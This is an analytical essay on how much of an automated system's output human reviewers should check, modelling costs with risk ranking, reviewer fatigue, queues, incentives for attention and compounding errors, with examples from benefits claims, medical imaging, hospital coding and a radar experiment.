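The two columns agree at 0% and 100%, where there is nothing to select. At every share in between, the linear model gives the wrong cost if the office can rank its claims by risk. Because reviewing the complex claims saves so much, an office that starts with the riskiest can review too many claims and still do better than with no review, until the share reviewed reaches about 78%.

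Chow found a closely related result in 1970 for the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies his work to quantum measurements, explains that the slope of the trade-off curve equals the rejection threshold. If an office reviews claims down to an error probability of 5%, sending 100 more claims from that margin to reviewers removes about five errors from the unreviewed pile. At a margin of 1%, it would remove only about one.

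The convexity proof holds only if the value of a check doesn't depend on how many other checks there are. This condition fails if a longer queue makes reviewers slower or less careful, and then the best share of cases to review can be different even for a well-ranked list.

### The riskiest claim is not always the likeliest error

So far every wrong decision has cost $100. If losses differ, the office should rank claims by expected saving, which can change the order a lot. For example, one claim might have a 2% chance of a mistake that would cost a family $1,000, and another a 5% chance of a $20 mistake. The second is more likely to be wrong, but checking it loses $1.39 on average, while checking the first saves $4.20.

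The river model is an extreme version of this, with costs of 100 units for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. Yu and colleagues calculate that, with a perfect reviewer, a day the software calls safe is worth checking if the chance of error is above 1%, while a day it calls dangerous is worth checking only if the chance is above 33%. In their test, the policy based on their own risk estimates sent 44% of days to review. The software had been wrong on 6.95% of those days, compared with 7.3% of all days. The rate was slightly lower on the reviewed days because the policy selected them by how costly an error would be as well as how likely it was.

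They also work out that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on any fixed set of cases being reviewed. For the 44% of days in their test, the break-even accuracy is 93.05%. They then simulate reviewers of different quality. The whole system was right 92.7% of the time without review, 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. Linear interpolation between the last two figures puts the break-even reviewer accuracy at about 93.0%, almost exactly as predicted. However, the simulation produced reviewer mistakes by flipping answers at random, so this mostly checks the algebra. Real reviewers may do worse on the cases that are hard for the software.

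This break-even is for accuracy, which counts a missed warm day and a false alarm as equally bad, so it can be misleading about cost. With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, accuracy fell to 84.2%, but the cost was 1.56 units a day, compared with about 2.6 for the software alone, because even a poor reviewer caught many of the 100-unit mistakes.

The cost figures from the same test include the cost of reviewing, so they allow a direct comparison of partial review with both corners. Sending every day to a perfect reviewer costs 1 unit a day. Using the software alone, with its cut-off moved to reflect the unequal costs, cost 0.596. A rule based on Chow's sent 31% of days to a perfect reviewer and cost 0.416. Partial review was cheapest, but most of the improvement on the original 2.6 came from moving the cut-off, which needs no reviewers. An office that wants fewer expensive errors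 should probably try that first.

### Evidence from eye scans and X-rays

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued early on that the choice between people and software need not be all or nothing. They studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar, where the task was to decide from photographs of the retina whether a patient needed to see a specialist soon. Several doctors graded each test photograph separately, then a group of doctors discussed it and agreed on a grade, which served as the right answer.

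Doctors alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5%, and the software alone about 4%. The best division of the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. An eye clinic manager who looked only at the averages would have given every photograph to the software.

The best split gave doctors more than the about 5% of photographs on which they were less likely than the software to be wrong, because Raghu and colleagues held the total number of doctors' grades fixed. Each photograph that went to the software freed a doctor to give a second or third opinion on another one. Part of the improvement therefore comes from extra opinions on hard cases. The benefits office's equation leaves out this gain because it allows only one check per claim.

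They ranked the photographs in two ways. The simpler way used only the software's own uncertainty. The other used separate models to predict doctors' errors and the software's errors, and gave doctors the photographs on which their predicted advantage was greatest. Both beat full automation and full human grading, but the second did better. It also found a larger group of photographs on which the software made no errors, 44% of the total compared with 35% for the first. If that result held up, automating this group would be worthwhile even for someone who thought a machine's error much worse than a doctor's.

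The 3.5% is the lowest point on a curve measured on the test photographs, so it may make the method look slightly better than it is, although Raghu and colleagues report the same pattern in a second dataset. The error rates also come from 2019 software. The relevant finding is that averages can hide a useful division of the work, and this remains possible with better software.

The gain can also be tiny. Pugnana and colleagues tested several ways of combining software with doctors on about 4,400 chest X-rays, using doctors' recorded opinions to simulate the expert. When the expert only judged whether a patient was healthy, the best combinations barely beat the expert alone. Results improved when the expert instead gave probabilities for four conditions, which the software combined with the image. Even then, the combination beat both the expert and the software only when the software decided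 no more than 5% of cases alone. These comparisons leave out the cost of the expert's time. If that time were free, a hospital with these results would do best by having the expert review all or nearly all cases. A realistic wage would lower the best share.

One difficulty is that handing a case to either a person or a machine wastes the other's information. Pugnana and colleagues illustrate this with an answer that depends on two yes-or-no facts, one available only to the software and the other only to the expert. The software and the expert are each right half the time, and no way of choosing between them does better, but anyone who has both facts is always right. A caseworker who sees the claim, the software's answer and the claimant's pay slips is in a better position than an expert who has to start again without the software's answer.

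### Hospital coding

*Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* (Chen, Hsu and Chen, 2026) compares random and targeted review. Hospitals assign standard diagnosis codes to each stay, and the codes affect how much the hospital gets paid. The researchers had software assign codes to 19,827 past admissions at a Boston hospital, then simulated review by replacing the software's codes with the correct ones for a chosen share of admissions.

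The error score gives more weight to codes that tend to appear in expensive admissions, and more weight to missing codes than to extra ones. The table shows how much of the total score each selection method removed.

| Share reviewed | Random | Least confident first | Highest estimated payment risk first | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 27.2% | 30.1% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 19.7% | 43.2% | 47.4% |
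| 50% | 50.1% | 55.6% | 75.4% | 79.4% |

The random column shows the linear model's assumption that reviewing each tenth of the admissions removes a tenth of the error. With selection by payment risk, the first tenth removes 27.2% of the error and the second another 16%. The next three tenths average 10.7% each, and the last five about 4.9% each.

With the same software and wages, a hospital can get a corner solution or a partial one depending on how it picks the cases to review. Suppose that reviewing a tenth of the admissions costs as much as removing 12% of the total error is worth. Random review removes only 10% of the error for each tenth reviewed, so a hospital that chooses at random should review nothing. If it reviews the riskiest cases first, the best of the shares in the table is 20%. If the cost fell to 8%, a hospital that chose at random should review everything, while one that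 used the ranking would do best at 50%.

The main simulation assumes that reviewers fix every error. When Chen and colleagues let them miss 30% of the errors, targeted review of 20% of admissions still removed 30.2% of the score, more than random review by perfect reviewers. They did not model reviewers who introduce new errors.

The bend in the curve is believable, but 43.2% isn't a reliable forecast of a hospital's savings, because the score doesn't measure money lost. When the researchers removed 20 important codes from admissions one at a time, only six of them ever changed the payment category under the US system. The score multiplies each admission's errors by its payment weight, and the targeted ranking uses an estimate of that same score, so some of the ranking's advantage comes from how the score is defined. The simulation also counts every admission as one review, although admissions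 had anywhere from 1 to 154 codes. The admissions with the highest estimated risk probably have more codes than average and would take longer to check, so reviewing 20% of admissions may well take more than 20% of the staff time.

### When the ranking is poor

In the hospital simulation, reviewing the least confident cases first was no better than random review at 20% and slightly worse at 10%. The software's confidence was accurate, in that codes it gave a 90% probability were right about 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues explain that confidence measured how likely an error was, while their score depended heavily on how expensive the admission was. Reviewing the least confident cases first worked better with the retina photographs, where the study counted each error equally.

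A manager can test a ranking without knowing how the software produced it, by comparing the error rate among the claims people check with the break-even rate. Review saves money overall only if the error rate is higher. If the benefits office checks 3,000 claims a day, those claims must include more than 111 errors. A random 3,000 would include 90, and the riskiest 3,000 include 265. An uninformative ranking does no better than random selection, so the linear model and its corner solution apply.

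An office can pass this test while reviewing the wrong share of its claims. If it reviewed the riskiest 75%, it would pass, since those claims contain about 287 errors and the review breaks even at 278, but it would waste money on 4,500 simple claims. To find the right share, the manager has to look at the error rate among the least risky claims that people still check.

Scores can also rank claims correctly but misstate their risk, which makes a threshold unreliable. Suppose the software reports a tenth of the true error probability for every claim, so that complex claims show 2.8% and all others show less. A manager who applied the 3.70% threshold to these scores would review nothing and lose the whole saving of $12,465 a day. A manager with a budget of 3,000 checks who started from the top of the list would still pick the right claims, because only the order matters for that.

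*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's rule assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people usually don't have in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the benefits office, that might mean one threshold for approvals and another for denials.

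Yu and colleagues measured how much unreliable probabilities can raise the cost. With their main model, whose probabilities were fairly reliable, the confidence rule cost 0.416 units a day. With a version deliberately made overconfident, the same rule cost 1.478, more than the 1 unit it would cost to have a perfect reviewer check every day. A separate model trained to predict errors reduced this to 0.566.

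That separate model wasn't always an improvement on confidence. For the main model, it was slightly better at telling errors from correct predictions, but it cost more (0.567 against 0.416). The decision about a day that the software calls safe depends on whether the risk is above or below 1%, and the separate model had only 1,195 past days from which to learn where that threshold was. A ranking can be better on average but worse near the threshold that determines the decision.

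Conditions can also change so much that past estimates are no use. Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other measuring stations, where its error rate was between 34% and 83%. Their safeguard raises the estimated risk to at least 50% on any day whose data look unlike the training data. It flagged every day at every station, so the policy became full review. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, this policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. The confidence rule, which still relied on the software's own probabilities, sent at most 36% of days to review and never had the lowest cost. Here the corner solution was a sensible response to not knowing which cases were risky. Yu and colleagues conclude that such a site needs its own calibration data before it relies on the system for long.

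## How do queues, fatigue and inattention change the best review share?

When claims differ in risk, the cost curve bends because the office first checks the claims where review is most useful. The curve can also bend when all claims are alike, if reviewers work differently when they have more to do. To isolate this effect, suppose every claim has the same 5% chance of being wrong. In the linear model, the best choice is then to check every claim, at a cost of $3.95 per decision.

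### Tired reviewers

Suppose the office has a fixed team, so a higher review share means more claims for each person. A team that checks hardly anything catches 80% of the errors it sees, and a team that checks everything catches 60%. If the catch rate falls steadily in between, it is d(r) = 0.8 − 0.2r, and the net cost of a check becomes

k(r) = 2 + 0.95 − 5(0.8 − 0.2r) = −1.05 + r.

Total cost is $5 plus r times this amount:

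C(r) = 5 − 1.05r + r².

The r² term changes the cost line from straight to U-shaped. The slope is now −1.05 + 2r, which is zero at r = 0.525. Cost is therefore lowest when the office checks 52.5% of claims, at $4.72 per decision, compared with $5.00 for no review and $4.95 for full review.

At this optimum, the average check still saves about half a dollar. The manager should stop there because reviewing another claim would make all the other checks slightly worse, and the combined loss would outweigh what the extra check saves. A manager who asked only whether the average check saved money would review every claim, saving just 5 cents per check and losing about four-fifths of the possible saving.

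Mild fatigue doesn't change the best review share. If fatigue from full review lowers the catch rate by less than 10.5 percentage points, the minimum of the cost curve lies beyond a 100% review share, so checking everything is still cheapest. At a 3% machine error rate, review loses money even with fresh reviewers, so the best share stays at zero.

The curve's bowl shape also depends on the team staying the same size. If the office hires reviewers in proportion to the work, each person's load is constant, the catch rate stays at 80%, and the curve becomes a straight line again. Fatigue is therefore a better argument for partial review in the short term, before the office can hire, than over several years.

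### An experiment with a radar screen

In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) measured how participants' accuracy changes with task load. Participants watched a simulated radar screen and labelled objects as hostile or not by looking up details such as speed and altitude and following a decision tree. Someone who followed the tree correctly would catch 87% of hostile objects and wrongly label 4.6% of the others as hostile.

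In the first experiment, each person did 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. The computer guessed the label of any object they didn't get to. The researchers used data from 18 of the 28 participants, excluding those who completed less than 55% of the tasks. The results roughly matched a simple model in which each object takes 12 seconds, so a person can label ten properly and the computer guesses the rest. Under this model, with 15 objects, the share of hostile objects caught falls to about 75% and the share of false alarms rises to about 20%.

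This effect comes from time pressure, not fatigue, because participants could rest between rounds. Removing the slowest participants may have made the effect look smaller than it is.

The second experiment used different participants, 14 of whom provided valid data. Software less accurate than a careful person processed batches of 30 objects and referred some to the participant. Kaza and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which objects to refer. A "blind" policy picked them at random, as the benefits office does when its claims are all alike. Using the accuracy figures from the first experiment, the researchers calculated that this policy should refer 7 of the 30. The number was low only because of the load, since the calculation did not count the participant's time. The researchers considered only loads from 6 to 15, so referring none or all of the objects was never an option.

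The other policy used the software's estimate of each object's risk. For every allowed load, it calculated how much each referral would save if the person had that many objects to label, then chose the load and objects with the largest total saving. Unlike a simple ranking, this accounts for how one more referral affects the others. The policy had lower costs than the blind policy, and the difference was far too consistent across participants to be chance. However, in the researchers' simulations, a policy that chose objects the same way but always referred the same number did almost as well, so most of the gain probably came from choosing better objects, not from adjusting the load.

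### Waiting in a queue

Reviewers who stay accurate under load can still fall behind. Suppose one branch of the benefits office receives 100 decisions an hour. Its three reviewers each take three minutes per claim, so together they can clear 60 an hour. Each hour a claim spends with them costs $5, mostly because a household is waiting for money. Claims that skip review go out immediately.

Claims arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others, so a review team needs spare time to catch up after busy hours. Without it, the backlog keeps growing. The linear model would give a best review share of 60% if 60 checks an hour were simply a cap, but that share would leave the team no spare time.

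Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait in a queue with a single server:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × S.

Here ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy, S is the average time per check, and v measures how much that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its average). For the branch, treat the three reviewers as a single reviewer who takes one minute on average, so S is 1/60 of an hour and ρ is 100r/60. With exponentially distributed check times, the usual textbook assumption, v is 1 and the middle factor disappears. Adding the check itself, a claim spends 1/(60 − 100r) hours with the team. The cost per decision is then

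C(r) = 5 − 1.05r + 5r/(60 − 100r).

| Review share | Average time with reviewers | Cost of delay per decision | Total cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $0 | $5.00 |
| 25% | 1.7 minutes | $0.04 | $4.77 |
| 43% | 3.5 minutes | $0.13 | $4.67 |
| 50% | 6 minutes | $0.25 | $4.73 |
| 55% | 12 minutes | $0.55 | $4.97 |
| 59% | 1 hour | $2.95 | $7.33 |
| 60% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

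The cost is lowest where one more check adds as much delay cost as it saves, which means 300/(60 − 100r)² = 1.05, so r = 0.43. The branch should leave room for about 17 more checks an hour than it makes, because the spare capacity limits delays. Checking too many claims is much worse than checking too few. Checking 25% of claims costs 10 cents more per decision than the optimum, while checking 59% costs $2.66 more.

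The best share falls as waiting becomes more expensive. It is 26% when waiting costs $20 an hour and zero at $63 or more, because even a one-minute check with no queue would then cost at least the $1.05 it saves. If every check took exactly the same time, the wait in the queue would halve and the best share would rise to 48%.

Size helps too. A branch with twice as many claims and twice the capacity needs spare capacity of only about 24 checks an hour, not 34, so it can also review 48% of its claims. An organisation can get this economy of scale by pooling the queues of several small teams.

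Congestion can also lead to a corner solution. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that handles some tasks entirely by hand and others by checking a draft from AI. If all tasks are alike and each draft gets the same amount of checking, the share of AI tasks that minimises waiting is 0% or 100%. Both kinds of task use the same people, so changing the share only changes the mixture of work in one queue, and as the AI share grows, the wait either only rises or only falls. The branch has an interior solution because an unreviewed claim takes none of the reviewers' time. If unreviewed errors came back to the same three people as appeals, the case for leaving claims unreviewed would be weaker.

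### Letting the backlog decide

A fixed share of 43% sends claims to review even when a queue has built up, and holds claims back when reviewers are idle. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study a rule that responds to the backlog. It sends a task to a person if

expected loss from automating it ≥ review fee + shadow price of a place in the queue.

The shadow price, here the future cost of one more task in the queue, rises with the backlog because a new task adds more delay when reviewers are already behind. The rule's risk threshold therefore rises as the queue grows, so people review only the riskier tasks during busy periods.

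With identical claims, this becomes a limit on the queue. The branch's best limit is to send a claim to review only if the reviewers have fewer than three already. In the long run, the reviewers have 0, 1, 2 or 3 claims about 10%, 17%, 28% and 46% of the time, respectively. They are busy 90% of the time and make 54 checks an hour, which save about $57 and cause delays that cost about $10. The cost per decision falls to $4.54, from $4.67 with the best fixed share. The branch also reviews more claims, and each spends an average of 2.3 minutes with the reviewers, down from 3.5.

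The 54% is an average over the day. At any moment the branch reviews either every new claim or none, so this is still a corner solution.

Wang and Rachev also model periods when the software is less reliable. Leaving a task unreviewed is then more harmful, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if the problem is likely to last, more risky tasks will arrive, which is a reason to save capacity for them. Their proof that the threshold should fall assumes that the first effect is larger. They also show that if the checks required by a safety rule exceed the reviewers' capacity on average, no threshold can both satisfy the rule and keep the queue under control. The organisation then has to hire people or accept fewer tasks.

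Their simulation is less convincing. The reported cost is 58.37 with a fixed threshold, 27.00 with one that adjusts to the queue, and 26.05 with one that also adjusts to the software's reliability. But the paper gives the total capacity of five reviewers, each handling 1.2 tasks a minute, as 7.5 tasks a minute, when it should be 6. It also says the fixed threshold causes massive queues, yet reports an average queue of only 0.22 tasks under it. It is plausible that adjusting the threshold lowers the cost, but I wouldn't rely on the size of the reported reduction.

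### How long should each check last?

So far every check has lasted three minutes. The office can also vary the depth of review, meaning the time a reviewer spends on each claim. As in Lijo's search formula, suppose an error survives V minutes of checking with probability e^(−V/κ), where κ is about 1.86 minutes. A minute of a reviewer's time costs θ, which is $0.67 at $40 an hour. Leaving false corrections aside for now, V minutes on a claim with error probability p(x) cost

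θV + p(x)L e^(−V/κ).

The first term is the reviewer's time and the second is the expected loss from an error the reviewer misses. One more minute is worth p(x)L e^(−V/κ)/κ, which is highest at the start and shrinks as the check goes on. If even the first moment is worth less than θ, the reviewer shouldn't open the claim. This gives a risk threshold of θκ/L, or 1.24%. Above it, the reviewer should continue until another minute is worth exactly θ, which happens at

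V = κ ln[p(x)L/(θκ)].

Bartolucci and Vivo derive a rule for how long people should spend checking each claim in an AI draft. A claim with a 0.5% risk gets no time, one with a 5% risk gets 2.6 minutes, and one with a 28% risk gets 5.8 minutes. Each doubling of risk adds only 1.3 minutes, because reviewers find the easiest errors early.

If opening a claim carries a 1% chance of making a correct decision wrong, however short the check, every review starts with an expected loss of about $1. This raises the threshold for review to about 3.5%, and at that point the best review length jumps from zero to 1.9 minutes.

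When other claims are waiting, each minute spent on one claim delays the rest, which raises θ. If θ doubles, the best check on a claim with a 5% risk falls from 2.6 minutes to 1.3, or to zero if false corrections are also counted. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, making risky drafts more common raised the risk threshold from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers who respond sensibly to a queue may therefore check less carefully when more of the work is risky.

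Reviewers can also check every claim in less depth instead of checking only a share of them. Suppose the office has 250 hours of reviewers' time a day for its 10,000 identical claims. Spending three minutes on each of half the claims would catch 200 errors and create about 48, for a net gain of 152. Spending ninety seconds on every claim would catch 276 and create 95, for a net gain of 181. But if the first minute of each check goes on opening the file, and the other two minutes catch 80% of errors, a ninety-second check leaves only thirty seconds for looking. Checking every claim then has a net gain of only about 71, much less than the 152 from checking half of them for three minutes each.

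### When more review makes each check better

Fixed costs make corner solutions more likely. Suppose any review requires a supervisor, training and a case-tracking system that together cost $3,000 a day. With tireless reviewers, full review saves $10,500 a day before this fixed cost, so it is still worthwhile. With the tiring team, the best share is an interior solution that saves only $2,756 a day before the fixed cost, so the office should move to the corner where it reviews nothing.

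Practice can have a similar effect. Suppose reviewers who see few claims catch only half of the errors, and the catch rate rises with the share to 80% at full review, so d(r) = 0.5 + 0.3r. Then

C(r) = 5 + 0.45r − 1.5r²,

which is a dome. Reviewing 20% of claims costs $5.03 per decision, slightly more than reviewing none, while reviewing all of them costs $3.95. A manager who ran a 20% trial would conclude that review doesn't work. It would be better to have a few people review full-time during the trial, so that they got as much practice as they would under full review.

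*The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model of how much practice people need to keep their skills. People work a share h of cases, learn at rate φ when the machine fails on one of them, and forget at rate γ on the cases they don't work. Skill stays constant when φph = γ(1 − h), so the required share is

h = γ/(φp + γ).

If φ is 20 times γ, people must work 50% of cases at a 5% machine error rate and 62.5% at 3%. A better machine makes fewer errors for people to learn from, so they need to see more cases. The effect is weaker if people also learn from checking right answers, and it disappears if they learn as much from those as from errors. Learning that much from right answers seems possible for a new caseworker and less likely for one with ten years' experience.

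Attention may also fall when errors are rare. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one, spent less time on each résumé, and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people also made less effort when the AI was confident. That can be sensible if the confidence is justified, but it makes the person less useful as a safeguard.

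If attention depends only on the machine's error rate, total cost still changes linearly with the review share. Suppose the catch rate is proportional to the error rate, at 80% when the machine errs 5% of the time and 48% when it errs 3% of the time. The break-even error rate then rises from 3.70% to about 4.30%, and at a 3% error rate each check loses $1.53 instead of $0.57. If attention depends instead on how many errors a reviewer sees in a week, a low review share reduces attention, and the cost curve can become dome-shaped.

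### The price of attention

An organisation can try to pay reviewers to be attentive, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that this becomes more expensive as machines improve. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). In their model, the employer can't observe effort, so it pays according to whether the final answer is right. A reviewer who accepts everything is already right whenever the machine is right, so effort earns extra pay only when the machine is wrong.

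Suppose a careful check takes 10 cents' worth more effort than accepting the machine's decision unchecked, and raises the share of errors caught from zero to 80%. If the office pays the reviewer R for each claim that ends up right, checking carefully raises expected pay by 0.8pR, where p is the machine's error rate. The raise must be at least $0.10 to make the effort worthwhile for the reviewer, so R must be at least 0.125/p. That is $2.50 when the machine errs 5% of the time, $4.17 at 3% and $12.50 at 1%. Over the same error rates, the loss that review could prevent falls from $5 per claim to $3 and then $1.

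Even if this payment replaces the usual $2 wage, a small drop in the error rate can change the best policy. At a 5% error rate, full review costs about $4.43 per decision, including missed errors and false corrections, and is still better than no review. At 3%, the pay alone is more than the $3 per decision the office would lose without review, so the office should drop review.

A small upgrade can make the office worse off. If the error rate falls from 5% to 4.6%, full review rises to about $4.57, because reviewers' attention costs more, and no review costs $4.60. Both are more than the old machine cost with reviewers. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research lists preferring less reliable AI among the rational responses, along with delaying adoption or relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures. In this example, that preference makes sense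 only for small upgrades, because below an error rate of about 4.4%, the better machine without reviewers is cheaper than the old one with them.

Yin and colleagues show that even with more complex pay formulas, the required pay grows without limit as errors become rarer if pay depends only on whether the final answers are right. However, their lower bound for general formulas rises much more slowly than 1/p. The result also assumes that pay is never negative, so the employer can't fine reviewers for mistakes.

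A bounty for each confirmed correction falls outside the theorem because the payment also depends on whether the machine was wrong. In the example, a bounty of $2.50 at a 5% error rate would provide the same incentive but cost only 10 cents per check on average. At a 0.1% error rate, the average cost would be the same, but the bounty would have to be $125, and a reviewer making 160 checks a day would earn one only about every eight days. Reviewers who dislike irregular pay would want more. The office would also have to verify each correction, or reviewers could collect bounties for changing right answers.

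Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If the office inserts a known error in 5% of the claims that reviewers see and pays $2.50 for each one they catch, the incentive stays the same regardless of the machine's accuracy. The bonuses cost about 10 cents per check, and the reviewers' time on planted claims adds about another 10 cents. The planted errors must look like real ones, and the office must make sure none of them leads to a payment. The paper's tests use simulated workers who respond to pay exactly as the model assumes, so the tests don't show how real people would react. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that targeted bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI, but increased mental effort and reduced the number of tasks people completed.

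Planted errors keep the cost of attention from growing without limit, but they don't make the machine's real errors more common. At a 3% error rate, each check in the benefits office already loses $0.57, and adding $0.20 for attention raises the loss to $0.77.

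## What if harm or machine cost grows faster than the automated share?

Tired reviewers and queues bend the cost curve because they make each extra check worth less. Unreviewed decisions can bend it too. If a wrong payment does more damage when many others go out at the same time, each additional claim the office releases without review adds more to the total cost than the one before. The machine may also cost more per claim as it handles a larger share of them.

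### Errors that make each other worse

The model of compounding errors mentioned earlier uses the unreviewed share, a = 1 − r. A reviewed decision costs c_r. An unreviewed one does expected harm of h if people check nearly everything else, and more if they don't. The cost per decision is

T(a) = (1 − a)c_r + ah(1 + βa).

The number β (beta) measures how strongly errors compound. If the office reviews nothing, the average harm per decision is h(1 + β). With β = 0.5, that is 50% more than the harm from an unreviewed decision when the office reviews almost all the others.

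The slope of this curve is h − c_r + 2βha. With β = 0 it is the same everywhere, which gives the usual corner. With a positive β it rises with a, and it reaches zero at

a* = (c_r − h)/(2βh).

This value lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if c_r is between h and h(1 + 2β). If h is at least c_r, even the first unreviewed decision causes at least as much harm as a check costs, so the office should review everything. If c_r is h(1 + 2β) or more, even the last unreviewed decision causes no more harm than a check costs, so the office should review nothing. Compounding can therefore make partial review the best choice where the office would otherwise review nothing, but never where it would otherwise review everything.

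The published example uses β = 1.5. For a low-stakes system, with harm described as a third of the review cost, it gives a* = 0.78, so people review 22% of actions. A ratio of exactly one third would give a* = 0.67 and a review share of 33%. The published figure requires a ratio of 0.30. The model's developers present it as conceptual and say that nobody has estimated its parameters.

In the benefits office at a 3% error rate, c_r is $2.97 ($2 in wages and $0.97 in false corrections), and h is the $2.40 of loss that a check would have prevented. Another $0.60 of loss comes from errors that reviewers would miss, so it is the same at every review share. With β = 0.5, a* is 0.57/2.40, or about 0.24, so the best review share rises from 0% to about 76%.

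| β | Best review share | Cost with no review | Cost at the best share | Cost with full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.57 |
| 0.1 | 0% | $3.24 | $3.24 | $3.57 |
| 0.2 | 41% | $3.48 | $3.40 | $3.57 |
| 0.5 | 76% | $4.20 | $3.50 | $3.57 |
| 1.0 | 88% | $5.40 | $3.54 | $3.57 |

The corner solution, checking nothing, remains optimal until β reaches about 0.12. Beyond that, the best share of decisions to check rises quickly, but its advantage over full review soon becomes small. At β = 0.5, checking everything would cost the office only about $680 a day more than checking the best share, while checking nothing would cost about $7,000 more.

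Compounding also makes the switch from no review to full review gradual. With β = 0.5, the best review share is zero up to an error rate of 1.86%, then rises to 14% at 2%, 51% at 2.5%, 76% at 3% and 94% at 3.5%. It reaches 100% at 3.70%, the break-even rate at which the linear model switches abruptly.

As with tired reviewers, a manager who looks only at averages will choose the wrong share of claims to leave unreviewed. With β = 0.5, the average harm from an unreviewed decision stays below the cost of a check until 47.5% of claims go unreviewed, which is twice the best share. At that point the office is no better off than if it reviewed every claim.

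The 76% also depends on the assumption that errors left behind by reviewers don't compound. Full review still leaves 157 wrong decisions a day, compared with 300 under no review. If the harm per error depends on the total number of wrong decisions, whoever made them, the cost of one error might be $100 × (1 + β × errors/300). Partial review is then cheapest only for β between about 0.20 and 0.38, and full review is cheapest at β = 0.5.

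### What could justify a value of β?

The most direct reason for compounding is that one decision feeds the next. The software might take a household's income from last month's file, so that a wrong figure produces another wrong payment unless someone checks it. Suppose an error causes a further error with probability q if the next decision goes unreviewed, and a check always breaks the chain. One original error then leads to

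1 + qa + (qa)² + … = 1/(1 − qa)

errors in all. To raise the total by 50% when nobody reviews anything, q has to be one third. This chain has a slightly different curve from the simple model, and gives a best review share of 70% instead of 76%.

A one-in-three chance of repetition is believable for monthly renewals of the same claim, but much less so for 10,000 separate households, whose claims are unconnected unless the software learns from its own past decisions. The best case for a large β is probably the one Srivastava and Sah point to, in which a system takes a sequence of actions on its own and failures may build up over several steps before anyone notices.

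They also analyse Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment reactivated old code. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 probability that a failure does harm, and calculate that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. This treats the loss from a single event as if it were an average over many. The incident shows how much damage an unchecked fault can do in a short time, but we can't determine how harm changes with the level of automation from one firm at one level.

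Correlated failures alone give little reason to expect harm to grow faster than the automated share. Suppose the software's 3% error rate is an average over 29 days at 2% and one day at 32%. If every error costs $100, the expected cost is the same as if the rate were 3% every day. An office that has to set one review share for the whole month should therefore still review either every decision or none.

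Bunching matters when the office can't handle many errors at once. Suppose its appeals team can correct 1,500 errors a day at $100 each, and each error beyond that costs $200 because households wait for months. With no review, the bad day produces 3,200 errors, and the excess adds an average of about $5,700 a day over the month. The cheapest fixed review share is now 68%, just enough to bring the bad day down to 1,500 errors. If the team could handle only 500, the bad day would exceed its capacity even with full review. The cost line would then be straight again, but this time full review would be cheapest.

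The 68% share saves about $1,800 a day compared with no review. If an office could recognise the bad day and review every claim on that day and none on the others, it would save about $13,300. For this kind of failure, an alarm is worth much more than a permanent partial share.

An organisation may also dislike bad periods more than their average cost implies. *Algorithmic Insurance* includes correlated errors from one version of a model among the shocks that can affect all claims in a period. In its model, the insurer adds a charge to the premium for the worst 5% of scenarios, so losses that occur together cost more to insure than losses spread over time. Such a charge can raise the value of review without making the cost of errors grow faster than the automated share, if each further check removes the same fraction of the risk.

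Loss of trust is harder to quantify. Most claimants carry on as before after a few wrong decisions, but after many, people whose decisions were right may start to appeal too, and every appeal takes staff time. Harm would then grow faster than errors, at least for a while. But an office that has already lost the public's trust may lose little more from another hundred mistakes, so the harm curve could flatten and favour a corner after all. I doubt a single β describes this well from 0% to 100% automation.

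To estimate β, an office would have to compare the cost per error at different review shares, not just the number of errors. With β = 0.5, an unreviewed error would cost about 27% more in a branch that left 80% of claims unreviewed than in one that left 20%. The office would also have to follow cases long enough to see the knock-on errors.

Until someone does this, the manager can average over the possibilities. If β is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, expected cost is the same as for β = 0.25, and the best review share is about 53%. Unlike in the linear model, uncertainty alone leads to partial review here, because one of the possible cost curves is bowl-shaped.

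### When a convex cost curve still gives a corner

As noted earlier, Srivastava and Sah overlook corner solutions in their general cost model. Their proof that a point of zero slope is a global minimum also contains a mistake. They add up the second derivatives of the costs of automation, oversight and harm, which measure how each curve bends, and note that none is negative. They conclude that total cost is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere, but this doesn't follow because all three second derivatives can be zero at once.

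The mistake doesn't affect the claim about a minimum, since any point of zero slope on a convex curve is a lowest point. But the proof doesn't show that such a point exists, and in the linear benefits office none does. To guarantee an interior optimum, the slope has to be negative at zero automation and positive at full automation. In the compounding model, this means c_r must lie between h and h(1 + 2β).

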